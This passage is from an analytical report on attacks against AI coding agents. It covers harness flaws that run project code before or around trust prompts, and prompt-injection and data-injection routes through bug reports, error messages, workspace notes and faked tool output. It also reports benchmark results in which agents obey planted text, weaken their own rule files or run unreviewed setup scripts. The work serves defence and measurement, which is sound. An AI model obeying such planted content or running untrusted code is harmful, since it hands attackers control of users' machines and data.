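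Testing was also the activity for which developers most often gave agents a lot of freedom (53% did so), and it was the riskiest task in Coding In Poisoned Repos. The connection is suggestive, but the freedom developers gave agents varied far more from one developer to another than from one activity to another. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask how closely the same people check commands they run themselves. That matters because someone who never inspected a package before installing it loses little scrutiny by delegating the installation.

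Speed is a weaker argument. Agents can install packages faster than people, but none of these studies measured whether speed itself leads to more successful attacks.

Predictable habits could matter more, since an attacker can prepare for a mistake that many copies of a model will make. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes research on attackers who register the names that models often invent, so that the mistake leads to a hostile package. Li and colleagues report that attackers have done this with skills, registering nonexistent packages that the skills' instructions had named. Human typing errors can also lead to hostile packages, but they are harder to predict than a name that a model produces repeatedly.

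*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) gives some evidence of how often agents create such openings. It examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, and when agents added one, they specified a version 75% of the time. They also drew on a more varied set of packages than earlier studies of language models had suggested. These findings are evidence that agents don't constantly use the same few packages or invent new ones. The study doesn't cover packages that an agent installs while working and leaves out of the finished change, or the existing dependencies it installs to get a project running.

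*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) directly compares agents with humans across 117,062 dependency changes. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.5% of the time, and humans 1.6%. The difference is real but small, and the agents and humans weren't necessarily doing the same work. A vulnerable package also differs from a hostile one, because it contains a mistake that an attacker might later exploit, whereas a trojan does its damage as soon as it runs.

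## Code that runs before the model has decided anything

In the attacks described so far, the model makes the tool call that leads to the harm, even if the call looks ordinary. A harness flaw, which is a defect in the software around the model, lets hostile code run without any decision by the model. Often the code has finished running before the user types a request.

Code can run before the model has decided anything because the harness takes several steps when a developer opens a project. It reads settings stored in the project's folder, which teams use to give everyone the same configuration. It may start helper programs that connect the agent to other services, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When these MCP servers are local, they run on the developer's machine like any other program. The harness also runs Git, the standard tool for tracking changes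 to code, to include recent changes in the first prompt. If a stranger supplied the folder, any of these steps can run the stranger's program.

As a safeguard, most coding agents show a workspace trust prompt, which asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. The approval prompts for individual commands come later, once the model starts making tool calls.

None of Anthropic's three layers against prompt injection helps when code runs before the model has received any input. The model's training makes no difference, the input probe has no tool result to scan, and the action classifier has no tool call to judge. A test that counts how often a model obeys planted text would give the same score whether or not the harness had such a flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of a flaw in the Codex desktop app that let an attacker's program run without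 a trust prompt, command approval "or interaction with a model".

### Settings that arrive with the project

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point describe three flaws they found in Claude Code. All three involved settings files included in a project, so anyone able to change the project could plant malicious settings.

One flaw involved hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as formatting code after each edit. A project could define a hook that ran at the start of a session. When the researchers accepted the trust prompt, their test program opened immediately. They had taken its wording about executing files "with your permission" to mean that they would be asked again first. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

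Another flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a project run code before the user had agreed to anything. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) Claude Code was supposed to ask before starting a project's MCP servers, but the project's own settings could approve them in advance. In the demonstration, the test program opened before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in September 2025, within three weeks of the report.

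CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker steal a user's API key without any hostile code on the victim's machine. A project setting could redirect Claude Code's traffic to the attacker's server, and the harness began sending requests containing the key before the user had answered the trust prompt. The key gives access to an Anthropic account and sometimes to files shared by a whole team. As with code execution that happens before the model acts, the model's resistance to planted text made no difference. In December 2025 Anthropic made the harness hold back all such requests until the user accepts.

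Other researchers found more ways around the trust prompt. Nizry reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Claude Code ran Git and acted on some project settings before showing the prompt. Anthropic had patched those flaws by mid-December 2025. In some later versions of Claude Code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), a malicious project could pass as a folder the user had already trusted. Codex had a similar problem in early versions of its command-line tool, which, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail*, loaded a project's settings and ran commands in them without asking the user.

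### Between trusting a project and the first prompt

Fixing all of that would not stop code from running after the user trusts a project and before they type anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) describes a way to run code at that point in both Codex and Claude Code.

Codex already had an extra protection for hooks. After trusting a project, the user still has to review each hook's exact definition before it can run, and again if the definition changes. The researchers got the same result without a hook by having the project define an MCP server. Codex started the server as soon as the trusted project opened, without the user or the model having to use it. The hook review also doesn't cover the contents of any script that a hook's definition refers to.

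Claude Code had no such second review. The researchers used project settings to change where the harness looked for Git, so its automatic checks ran a program from the project instead. The session then continued normally. Cursor had a related flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security firm Mindgard reported it in December 2025 and published the details seven months later, when it was still unpatched.

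Datadog Security Labs argue that a list of forbidden settings will always be incomplete, because any program can use its settings to decide what to run. They advise users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without passwords or keys.

Attackers already use this approach. In a campaign that Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects in the code editor Visual Studio Code, which then ran a task defined in the project files. In another case, three malicious npm packages added hooks to Claude Code that ran whenever the developer reopened a compromised project.

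### Git settings in seven agents

On 1 September 2026 the security firm Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws, which it called GitSpawn, in seven agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. Seven of the flaws used a Git feature that calls a helper program to speed up the search for changed files. The settings in a project's own Git folder can name that program, so harnesses that ran Git at startup without disabling the feature ran whatever program the project's author had chosen. The eighth flaw, in Claude Code, used a different Git setting that Manifold has not named. Manifold wrote that the vulnerability is "not in the model, or in anything new."

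*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the code ran before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user logged in, and in Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke.

Cloning a project, the usual way of downloading one through Git, doesn't copy the settings that GitSpawn relies on. The victim has to receive the folder as files, perhaps in a zip archive or on a shared drive, and then open it with an agent. GitSpawn is therefore harder to spread than the flaws Check Point found, which survived cloning. But people do receive projects this way, for instance from a client or a departing contractor, and they may well open one with an agent to find out what is in it. Heaton found no reports of anyone exploiting these flaws.

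OpenAI published three advisories about Git settings on the same day. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the command-line tool and the desktop app, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) and the advisory quoted earlier cover only the desktop app. In each case, the code ran outside Codex's sandbox without the user's approval. Contestants had shown one of the desktop flaws at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition. The target only had to open a malicious folder, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). That flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, against 7.3 for the other two. The higher score assumes that the user does nothing, which contradicts the advisory's text, so the gap is poor evidence that this flaw was more dangerous.

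A fourth OpenAI advisory from that day, covered in MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), concerns a fault in the check that determines which commands are safe enough to run without approval. To exploit it, an attacker needed Codex to follow instructions in a malicious project. The resulting command could alter Codex's settings, which might later start a hostile MCP server. A prompt injection test could catch the first step, where Codex follows the planted instructions, but it couldn't catch any part of the three Git attacks.

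By the time of the disclosure, OpenAI, Cursor and goose had released fixes, and Anthropic had closed the main route in Claude Code. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable, as was Claude Code through its paid cloud review feature. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) still listed one Claude Code route as unresolved on 28 September. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates. Other people had evidently found the same flaws independently, so the flaws can't have been very hard to find.

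Visual Studio Code had the same problem in 2021, and Microsoft solved it by not running Git until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in November 2025, but by version 2.1.193 the harness was again running Git too early. paddo argues that Anthropic now relies on removing dangerous Git settings each time the harness calls Git, so every new feature has to include the same protection. This is an outsider's reading of the fixes, but it would explain why the cloud review feature was exposed after Anthropic had closed the main route.

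An exploit for this kind of harness flaw usually works reliably on an affected version and stops working after a proper fix, whereas a model's response to planted text varies from run to run. A user therefore learns more from the version number than from any success rate, as long as later versions don't reintroduce the flaw.

### Plugins that changed after review

All the flaws above start with a folder from someone else, but AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw that could affect developers working on their own projects. It involves plugins, which are add-ons that an agent installs from an online marketplace. The owner of a harmless plugin might replace it with a malicious one once people trust it, so marketplaces can "pin" a plugin by recording the identifier of the exact version that someone reviewed.

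Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make them install different code while they still reported the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) explains that if automatic updates were on, the user didn't have to click anything.

The fix is a single check after the download that stops the installation if the code doesn't match the pin. Marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the check has to happen in the harness. Anthropic and OpenAI both added this check. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Microsoft had not fixed Copilot and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI, because it is retiring the product.

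Attackers need control of a plugin's repository, which is an obstacle, but they don't necessarily have to be its original owner. In earlier research, AIR Security reported that 925 skills already in use, on 134,000 agents, could be hijacked by taking over the repositories behind them. The company sells its own marketplace, which it says was unaffected, so it has an interest in making the others look unsafe. Still, two vendors did add the missing check.

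### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

The table compares the main disclosures by how they relate to the two prompts that are supposed to protect the user.

| Flaw | Trust prompt | Approval for the specific action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks in Claude Code | Code ran after the user accepted | None | Clearer warning in August 2025 |
| MCP servers in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536) | Code ran before the user answered | None | Fixed in September 2025 |
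| Redirected traffic in Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852) | API key leaked before the user answered | None | Fixed in December 2025 |
| MCP servers in Codex and a substitute for Git in Claude Code | Code ran after the user accepted | None | Both worked in the study published in August 2026 |
| GitSpawn | Code ran before the user accepted in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, and without any trust prompt in Codex's desktop app | None | Three agents and one route in Claude Code still open on 1 September 2026 |
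| Plugin4Shell | Irrelevant, since the user had already accepted the plugin | None with automatic updates | Fixed in Claude Code and Codex only |

Sandboxes didn't help much either. The harness started these programs directly, so they never went through the command tool that Codex's sandbox covers. MCP servers also run with the user's full privileges, according to Adversa AI's May 2026 study *TrustFall*. Confining them would require a sandbox around the whole agent.

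*TrustFall* also gives the clearest account of how Anthropic sees trust prompts. It shows that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusts its folder, and that a project can approve its own servers in advance. Anthropic declined the report. It considers accepting the trust prompt to be consent to the project's entire configuration, so in its view code violates a security boundary only if it runs before the prompt.

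There is a good case for this rule, because shared settings are useful to teams and a developer who trusts a project will probably run its code soon anyway. The rule also helps Anthropic decide clearly which reports describe a vulnerability. But Anthropic hasn't always followed it strictly. Check Point's hooks ran after the user had accepted the prompt, and Anthropic still published a security advisory and changed the warning.

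The user hadn't consented in the cases of CVE-2025-59536, CVE-2026-21852 and GitSpawn in Claude Code, so consent can't excuse them. Under Anthropic's own rule, these are violations. Plugin4Shell differs because the user had agreed to one version of the code and received another.

For code that runs after the prompt, the dispute is about what the user knew. Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to draw the boundary at the prompt but argues that the prompt doesn't tell users enough for them to consent. Older versions of Claude Code warned that MCP servers could execute code and offered to open the project without them. Since version 2.1, the prompt has asked only whether the user created or trusts the project, with "yes" selected by default. The clearer warning that Anthropic added after Check Point's report appears to be gone. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name.

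Adversa's objection is persuasive. Many people would take "trust this folder" to mean that the agent may work there, and wouldn't expect a program to start immediately with access to their other files. Claude Code doesn't treat trust as consent to everything. It ignores some settings when they come from a project, and shows a separate red warning if a project tries to turn off permission prompts. Anthropic replies that these settings affect a different part of the system, where the warning is an additional layer of defence.

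Even with a better prompt, someone who opens an unfamiliar project to have the agent check it for malware has to say whether they trust it before the agent has looked. Organisations can avoid relying on that answer by centrally blocking projects from approving their own MCP servers, but Adversa's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the firm hadn't often seen secure configurations of this kind.

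The consent argument is weakest when nobody is there to answer the trust prompt. Many teams run Claude Code on servers that automatically check proposed changes to a project, and Claude Code skips the prompt there. Adversa AI demonstrated that a proposed change from an outsider could make the server start a hostile program, which could read any passwords and keys available during the check.

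## Mixed cases and a test for telling the attacks apart

Harness flaws are fairly easy to recognise because the model plays no part in them. Classification is harder when an agent reads an attacker's text and then runs the same attacker's code, since the attack may have needed both. Published definitions leave room for argument about such cases. The five questions below are one way to apply the definitions of prompt injection, trojan-style code execution and harness flaws:

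1. Did the model take a turn before the hostile code ran?
2. Did the attacker's text ask for the harmful step?
3. Did the agent's goal depart from the user's request?
4. If someone removed the attacker's words, would the attack still work?
5. If someone made the code harmless, would any harm remain?

If the code ran before the model took a turn, the attack exploited a harness flaw and the other questions are unnecessary. Otherwise, the questions distinguish clear cases of prompt injection from clear cases of Trojan-style code execution. When an email gets an agent to forward confidential messages, the email contains an instruction to take the harmful step, and the agent adopts a new goal. This is prompt injection, which needs no hostile code and fails without the instruction. When a user asks an agent to run tests and one of them is poisoned, the agent's goal doesn't change. Removing the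 hostile code would stop this Trojan-style attack, which doesn't depend on any text to persuade the agent.

Researchers can run experiments that remove the words or disarm the code. Nakibly and Babo removed the words when they stripped the hidden comments from real attacks on GitHub.

In mixed cases the answers can conflict, usually because the text asked for a step that was also a sensible part of the user's task. The answer about the agent's goal should then take priority. Coding agents routinely follow strangers' text, because they need a project's setup notes to set it up. *RepoGuardBench*, a test of coding agents, describes such files as both program context and potential instruction channels. A prompt injection gives the attacker's text the user's authority, which shows when the agent does something the user's request doesn't cover. This weighting is a judgement, and anyone who cares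 more about whether the text asked for the step will classify some of the cases below differently.

### Four public cases

Four publications from 2026 are useful for trying out the questions. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), written for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, describes an attack. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tests agents on bug reports containing malicious requests. Friendly Fire, a demonstration by the AI policy research group AI Now Institute, attacks an agent during a security review. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a harmless request leads an agent to something harmful.

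The model took a turn before any hostile code ran in all of these cases, so the table covers only the other four questions.

| Case | Did the text ask for the step? | Did the goal depart? | Would it work without the words? | Would harm remain without the code? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's setup step | Yes, as routine setup | No | Probably not | No | Trojan-style code execution, guided by text |
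| Harmless requests that lead to setup scripts | Yes, as routine setup | No | Not tested | No | Trojan-style code execution, guided by text |
| Friendly Fire | Yes, as a recommendation | Debatable | No | No | Mixed, closer to trojan-style code execution |
| IssueTrojanBench: installing a package | Yes | Debatable | No | No | Mixed, closer to prompt injection |
| IssueTrojanBench: weakening the agent's rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Prompt injection |

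In the 0DIN demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed what they listed and hit an error that named a missing setup step. It ran that step, which fetched malicious code from outside the project and gave the attacker control of the machine under the developer's account. The project itself contained no malicious code for a reviewer or scanner to find.

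Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, but they also write that Claude Code only "decided to fix an error". SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* similarly warns of "indirect prompts" hidden in the project, but then reports that the project has no malicious instructions or code. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have run the same step with the same result, so the attack didn't depend on redirecting the agent.

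Hall and Engelbrecht's proposed remedy also suits hostile code better than planted instructions. They want agents to show users what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. That would do little against an email with planted instructions to forward private messages.

Ding and colleagues studied almost the same attack but gave it a different label. They built 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer using screenshots. Every user request was harmless, a setting they explicitly distinguish from prompt injection. In 13 tasks, a project's README (its introductory documentation) led the agent to a harmful script. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in ten of these tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in nine. A task counted if any of three runs caused harm, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

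Neither model opened a setup script before executing it in any of those runs. Opus did inspect a suspicious script that arrived by email, identified it as stealing passwords and keys, and refused to run it. Ding and colleagues suggest that a tidy project with a well-written README makes the model less suspicious than a file on its own. The tests covered only 13 tasks and two older models, so this is a plausible pattern rather than a fixed limit. Bagmar and Saraf later saw Claude Opus 4.8 read a suspicious package before deciding not to install it.

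Some users in these tasks told the agent to follow the README step by step, which amounts to giving the README's instructions the user's authority. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection. When a user asks an agent to follow a public guide, the agent treats outside data as instructions because it is trying to help, not because an attacker started the process.

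Friendly Fire is harder to classify. The user asked the agent to test the security of an open-source library. The library's documentation recommended a bundled security checker, which started a hostile program. The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5 in a similar mode. AI Now reports repeated successes but no success rate. In some runs, the models detected discrepancies in the files and ran the program anyway.

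AI Now calls the documentation a prompt injection. When it asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained any prompt injection attempts, neither model found any. AI Now takes this as evidence that the injection was well hidden. But honest documentation also recommends a project's own tools, so there may have been very little to find.

The attack depended on both text and code. AI Now found that making the program look safe wasn't enough to get the agents to run it, and that the recommendation was also needed. Friendly Fire is closer to trojan-style code execution because running a security checker is a reasonable way to do "security testing". If the user had asked the agent only to read the library, running anything from it would have gone beyond the request, and the same files would have made the attack a prompt injection.

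### Malicious requests in bug reports

Despite its name, IssueTrojanBench mostly tests prompt injection. Singh and colleagues started with six ordinary bug reports from two Python projects and generated 696 malicious versions, which varied in what they asked for and where the malicious request appeared, such as in a comment or an attached PDF. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5%. Because it uses only six original reports and one wording of the user's request, the benchmark is better for comparing these agents than for estimating how often real attacks succeed.

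In *IssueTrojanBench*, Vaughan (2026) gives the rates by agent as 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. The spread probably reflects which models each agent ran rather than a difference between the products. Vaughan lists two models for every agent, which doesn't fit the overall total. The numbers do fit if Codex ran two GPT models, Cursor ran the same two plus Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Code ran only Sonnet. In that case, Sonnet's rate was 41.1% in both Cursor and Claude Code, the GPT models averaged 79.2% in both Codex and Cursor, and the choice of harness made no difference. That agrees with the finding by Singh and colleagues that nearly all refusals came from the models rather than the software around them.

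The rates by type of request, also from Vaughan, varied even more:

| What the bug report asked for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Installing the attacker's package | 96.6% |
| Weakening the rules that govern the agent | 84.7% |
| Planting a script that would run again later | 59.8% |
| Overloading the machine | 24.9% |

Installing a package is a normal part of fixing a bug, but overloading a machine isn't, so the agents may have judged requests mainly by how ordinary they looked. This also makes the package attack hard to classify, because the user never asked for the package but the agent may have believed the fix needed it. The harm would come from the package's code, so replacing it with a harmless package would leave the user with only an unwanted package.

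Weakening the agent's rules is a simpler case. The agent edits an instruction file that governs its own behaviour. This edit is unrelated to the bug and involves no hostile program. The harm outlasts the session because later sessions start with the weaker rules.

### When one kind of attack leads to the other

Classifying an incident by its last step can hide how it started. Willison (2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Adnan Khan found in the GitHub project of Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort new bug reports and let it run commands. The prompt included each report's title, so anyone could use a title to tell Claude Code to install a package of their choosing. The attack starts as a prompt injection, because sorting bug reports doesn't require installing a stranger's software, and continues as hostile code execution once Claude Code installs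 the package.

A defence could break this chain at either point. The agent could refuse the instruction, which would keep the package out, or a sandbox might limit the damage if the agent installed it anyway. A test that stops as soon as the agent obeys would not show whether the sandbox limited the damage, and one that checks only for stolen data might not reveal that the agent had obeyed.

The order can also be reversed, with running code delivering the injected text. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied projects in which different teams control different parts of the software. The attacker controls one running part, such as a server that the victim's program has to contact, and puts instructions in the error messages that part returns. The victim's agent reads these messages while debugging. In a simple research harness, five models carried out the attacker's instructions in 2,845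 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). The attack success rate was 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code.

This is prompt injection, even though a running program delivers the text. The program does no damage on the victim's machine unless the agent acts on that text. But the delivery matters a lot, as Fu and colleagues showed by giving two models the same malicious text in three places.

| Where the model met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
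|---|---|---|
| A static file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the program's activity | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned by something the agent had just run | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An agent that has just caused an error has a good reason to do what the error message suggests. A test that planted the text only in files would have made at least these two models look much safer than they were.

Fu and colleagues call their attack "direct" because a live program sends the instructions to the agent. In NIST's terminology it is indirect, since the attacker isn't the user. Readers comparing results need to check which meaning a paper uses.

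The attack was also hard to prevent with instructions to the model. A general warning about misleading tool output left the attack success rate at 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An explicit list of forbidden actions reduced it to 6.0%, but the model then completed only 60.7% of a matching set of legitimate requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, the list reduced the attack success rate to 11.3% and the completion rate for legitimate requests to 20.7%. A rule against changing file permissions, for instance, blocks necessary changes along with malicious ones unless it also depends on who asked for the change.

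### Planted text that waits for a later session

Injected text can also remain in an agent's files until a later session. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "multi-step trojan attack" and gives an example in which no single step looks very suspicious. A project note says every release report needs a short diagnostic section. Another file later defines that section as text copied from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent puts the private text into a shared document.

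"Trojan" has yet another meaning here, because the hidden part is text in the agent's workspace. The attack needs neither a hostile program nor a tampered model. By the five questions, it is a delayed prompt injection. The questions have to cover the whole sequence, starting when the attacker's text first entered the workspace, because someone who looked only at the last session would see an agent following its own project's rules.

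Tan and colleagues built a benchmark of 339 such attacks, plus 23 control cases for measuring false alarms. The attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time against GPT-5.4 in a simulated workspace. No attacks succeeded against the same model in preliminary runs on two older prompt injection tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The researchers designed their benchmark to be harder, and some of the preliminary runs were small, so the size of the gap isn't very informative. But a model can detect malicious instructions that appear and take effect in one context and still miss those it has saved and reloaded.

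Whenever the agent writes to a sensitive file, the proposed defence checks for text that looks like a rule, traces its source, and removes the text if the source isn't trusted. Checking only the final action would often be too late, since by then the rule already looks like part of the workspace.

### Attacks that falsify facts

In agent data injection, the attacker misleads the agent about facts instead of giving it orders. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes attacks that disguise an outsider's text as information generated by trusted software. An email program, for example, records who sent each message. If text inside one email looks enough like the record of another email, the model may treat it as a separate message from someone the user trusts.

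Their formal definition shows how this differs from ordinary prompt injection. Let *I* be the instructions from the user and the agent's developer, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text. A plus sign means that the attacker's text is embedded in something else. In ordinary prompt injection, which they call instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

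LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

The left sides are identical because in both cases the attacker can write only in untrusted places. The attacks differ in how the model misclassifies the text. If it treats the text as an instruction, it abandons the user's task for the attacker's. If it instead takes the text as a trusted fact, it continues the user's task but bases its decisions on something false.

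One of the demonstrations targets agents that review proposed code changes. The attacker's proposal includes text that looks like the result of an earlier tool call, and the agent accepts the change without reviewing the code. The text doesn't have to give the agent any orders, and the user wanted the agent to decide whether to accept the change. The attack fails without this text, and accepting an unreviewed change is a failure even before any of the new code runs. This combination of answers fits neither prompt injection in the narrow sense nor trojan-style code execution, so agent data injection is best treated as a third kind.

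In another, less clear-cut demonstration, a comment on a bug report appears to come from one of the project's maintainers, and the agent runs the malicious commands in the comment. The attacker supplies both false information and a request, and the request works because the agent is wrong about who made it.

Defences against planted instructions can miss these attacks. Choi and colleagues found that instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against leading agent defences, while data injection succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The detector that Edelman's group proposed would probably miss them too, because the attacker imitates software rather than the user.

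*SPA* (2026) shows how easily the terms can shift in meaning. It defines prompt injection as embedding adversarial instructions so that a model departs from its task. But it also includes attacks on an agent's data among the ways a prompt injection can do harm, and notes that these attacks need no explicit instruction. For example, an agent might make the payment its user requested but send the money to an account number the attacker supplied.

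### How OWASP and MITRE divide the attacks

Two widely used security catalogues also separate these attacks, but neither divides them in quite the same way as the five questions. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, released a list of the top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. The first is "Agent Goal Hijack", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path. Altering an agent's objectives is close to what the five questions cover when they ask whether its goal departed from the user's request. Altering its "decision path" is broader and could include introducing a false fact that changes a decision without changing the goal.

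Hostile code could belong in either of two other entries. "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" covers compromised tools, plugins and prompts, while "Unexpected Code Execution" covers agents that run unsafe code without proper isolation or review. A poisoned package fits both, because the first entry describes where the danger came from and the second describes what happened next. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* adds that crafted prompts can trigger unexpected code execution, so the Cline attack would fit all three entries. OWASP lists memory poisoning separately, and that entry best matches planted text that takes effect in a later session.

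The overlap is fine in a list meant to remind developers of what can go wrong. But it makes the entries unsuitable for counting attacks, because two people could correctly file the same incident under different entries.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry for prompt injection, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, covers malicious prompts that arrive directly, indirectly or when an event triggers them. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* describes a separate technique in which a victim's agent uses a tool that an attacker has tampered with. According to MITRE, such a tool may then carry out a prompt injection. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, describes another technique, "AI Agent Context Poisoning", as manipulating the context that an agent's model uses. This would include the workspace attacks and probably agent data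 injection.

ATLAS is better suited to mixed cases because it can record one incident as several techniques in sequence. An analyst could record the Cline attack as a prompt injection followed by the installation of a malicious package. Neither catalogue's categories directly record whether the agent was still doing what its user asked, which determines whether a check against the user's request could have stopped the attack.

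### Broad and narrow definitions of prompt injection

Much of the disagreement about these cases comes from how broadly people define prompt injection. A broad definition covers any outside content that steers an agent towards harm, which would include Hall and Engelbrecht's setup notes, AI Now's documentation and the false facts of Choi and colleagues. Under a narrow definition, these count only if the model mistook the text for an instruction from its user. UK Government BEIS's *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, is close to the narrow definition because it measures whether agents execute hidden malicious instructions.

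There is a good argument for defining prompt injection broadly. Users care whether an attacker can take over their machine, not whether the text that helped was an order, a recommendation or a lie. Attackers can rewrite an order as friendly documentation once models learn to refuse orders. If prompt injection covers only text that looks like a command, a vendor could appear to solve the problem while attackers change their style. This is more than a theoretical worry, because OpenAI reports a drift towards social engineering.

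But an agent has to be steered by outside content to be useful, as when a bug report directs it to a bug or an error message helps it find a fix. Under the broad definition, which influences count as attacks therefore has to depend on the outcome. The definition also groups failures that need different remedies under one name. Training a model to ignore planted orders won't help it know what a setup script will download. Even the broad definition doesn't cover a poisoned test that runs without the agent reading it, although people sometimes call that prompt injection too.

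The narrow definition makes it clearer what a defence is supposed to do. Anthropic's input probe and action classifier are both reasonable defences against prompt injection in this sense, and a test that uses the same definition can show how well they work.

The definition's main drawback is that a vendor can report no successful prompt injections while its users remain exposed to closely related attacks. It also gives vendors an incentive to argue that an embarrassing attack was something else. People argued over the same boundary after the August 2026 demonstration against auto mode. An agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal whether it treated a sentence as an order or as useful information. Ye and colleagues could examine this inside open models, but outside researchers can't do the same with Claude or GPT-5.5.

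The narrow definition is still better for interpreting a success rate, as long as the other kinds of attack get separate rates. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a study of a defence for coding agents, shows that separate rates are practical. It combines each of 85 attack goals with four ways of reaching the agent, one of which is code that runs as a side effect of the agent's work. Because the goals stay the same, a difference in success rates would show which route the defence handles badly, regardless of how that route is labelled.

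## What the zero per cent results measured

Anthropic's August 2026 post reports a zero per cent success rate for something close to this narrow kind of prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on any of the three models succeeded.

Some people drew strong conclusions from this result. Willison quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic as writing that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta", which is Willison's own phrase for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a similarly hopeful conclusion from a different zero per cent result, which Anthropic reported when it released Opus 5. Neither measurement is in doubt,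 but how much each one shows depends on which attacks the testers tried and how well the models did without auto mode.

### What Trajectory Labs tested

Anthropic commissioned the test but was not shown the scenarios, so it could not train its models or tune auto mode on them. Trajectory Labs used the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July 2026. An attack counted only if it reached an irreversible, potentially harmful action, such as a data leak, financial fraud or phishing for login details.

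That criterion is harder for an attacker to meet than the one in AIShellJack, where running a similar command was enough. Under Trajectory Labs' definition, an agent that followed planted text for a few steps and then stopped would presumably count as having resisted. The definition is reasonable, since users care about damage, but the zero per cent result doesn't show that the models never followed planted text.

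| Product and mode | Model | Attack success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

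The counts for Codex follow from the percentages. The count for Claude Code without permission checks is based on the assumption that the average covers the same three models. Auto-review is Codex's nearest equivalent to auto mode, and Full Access removes the checks.

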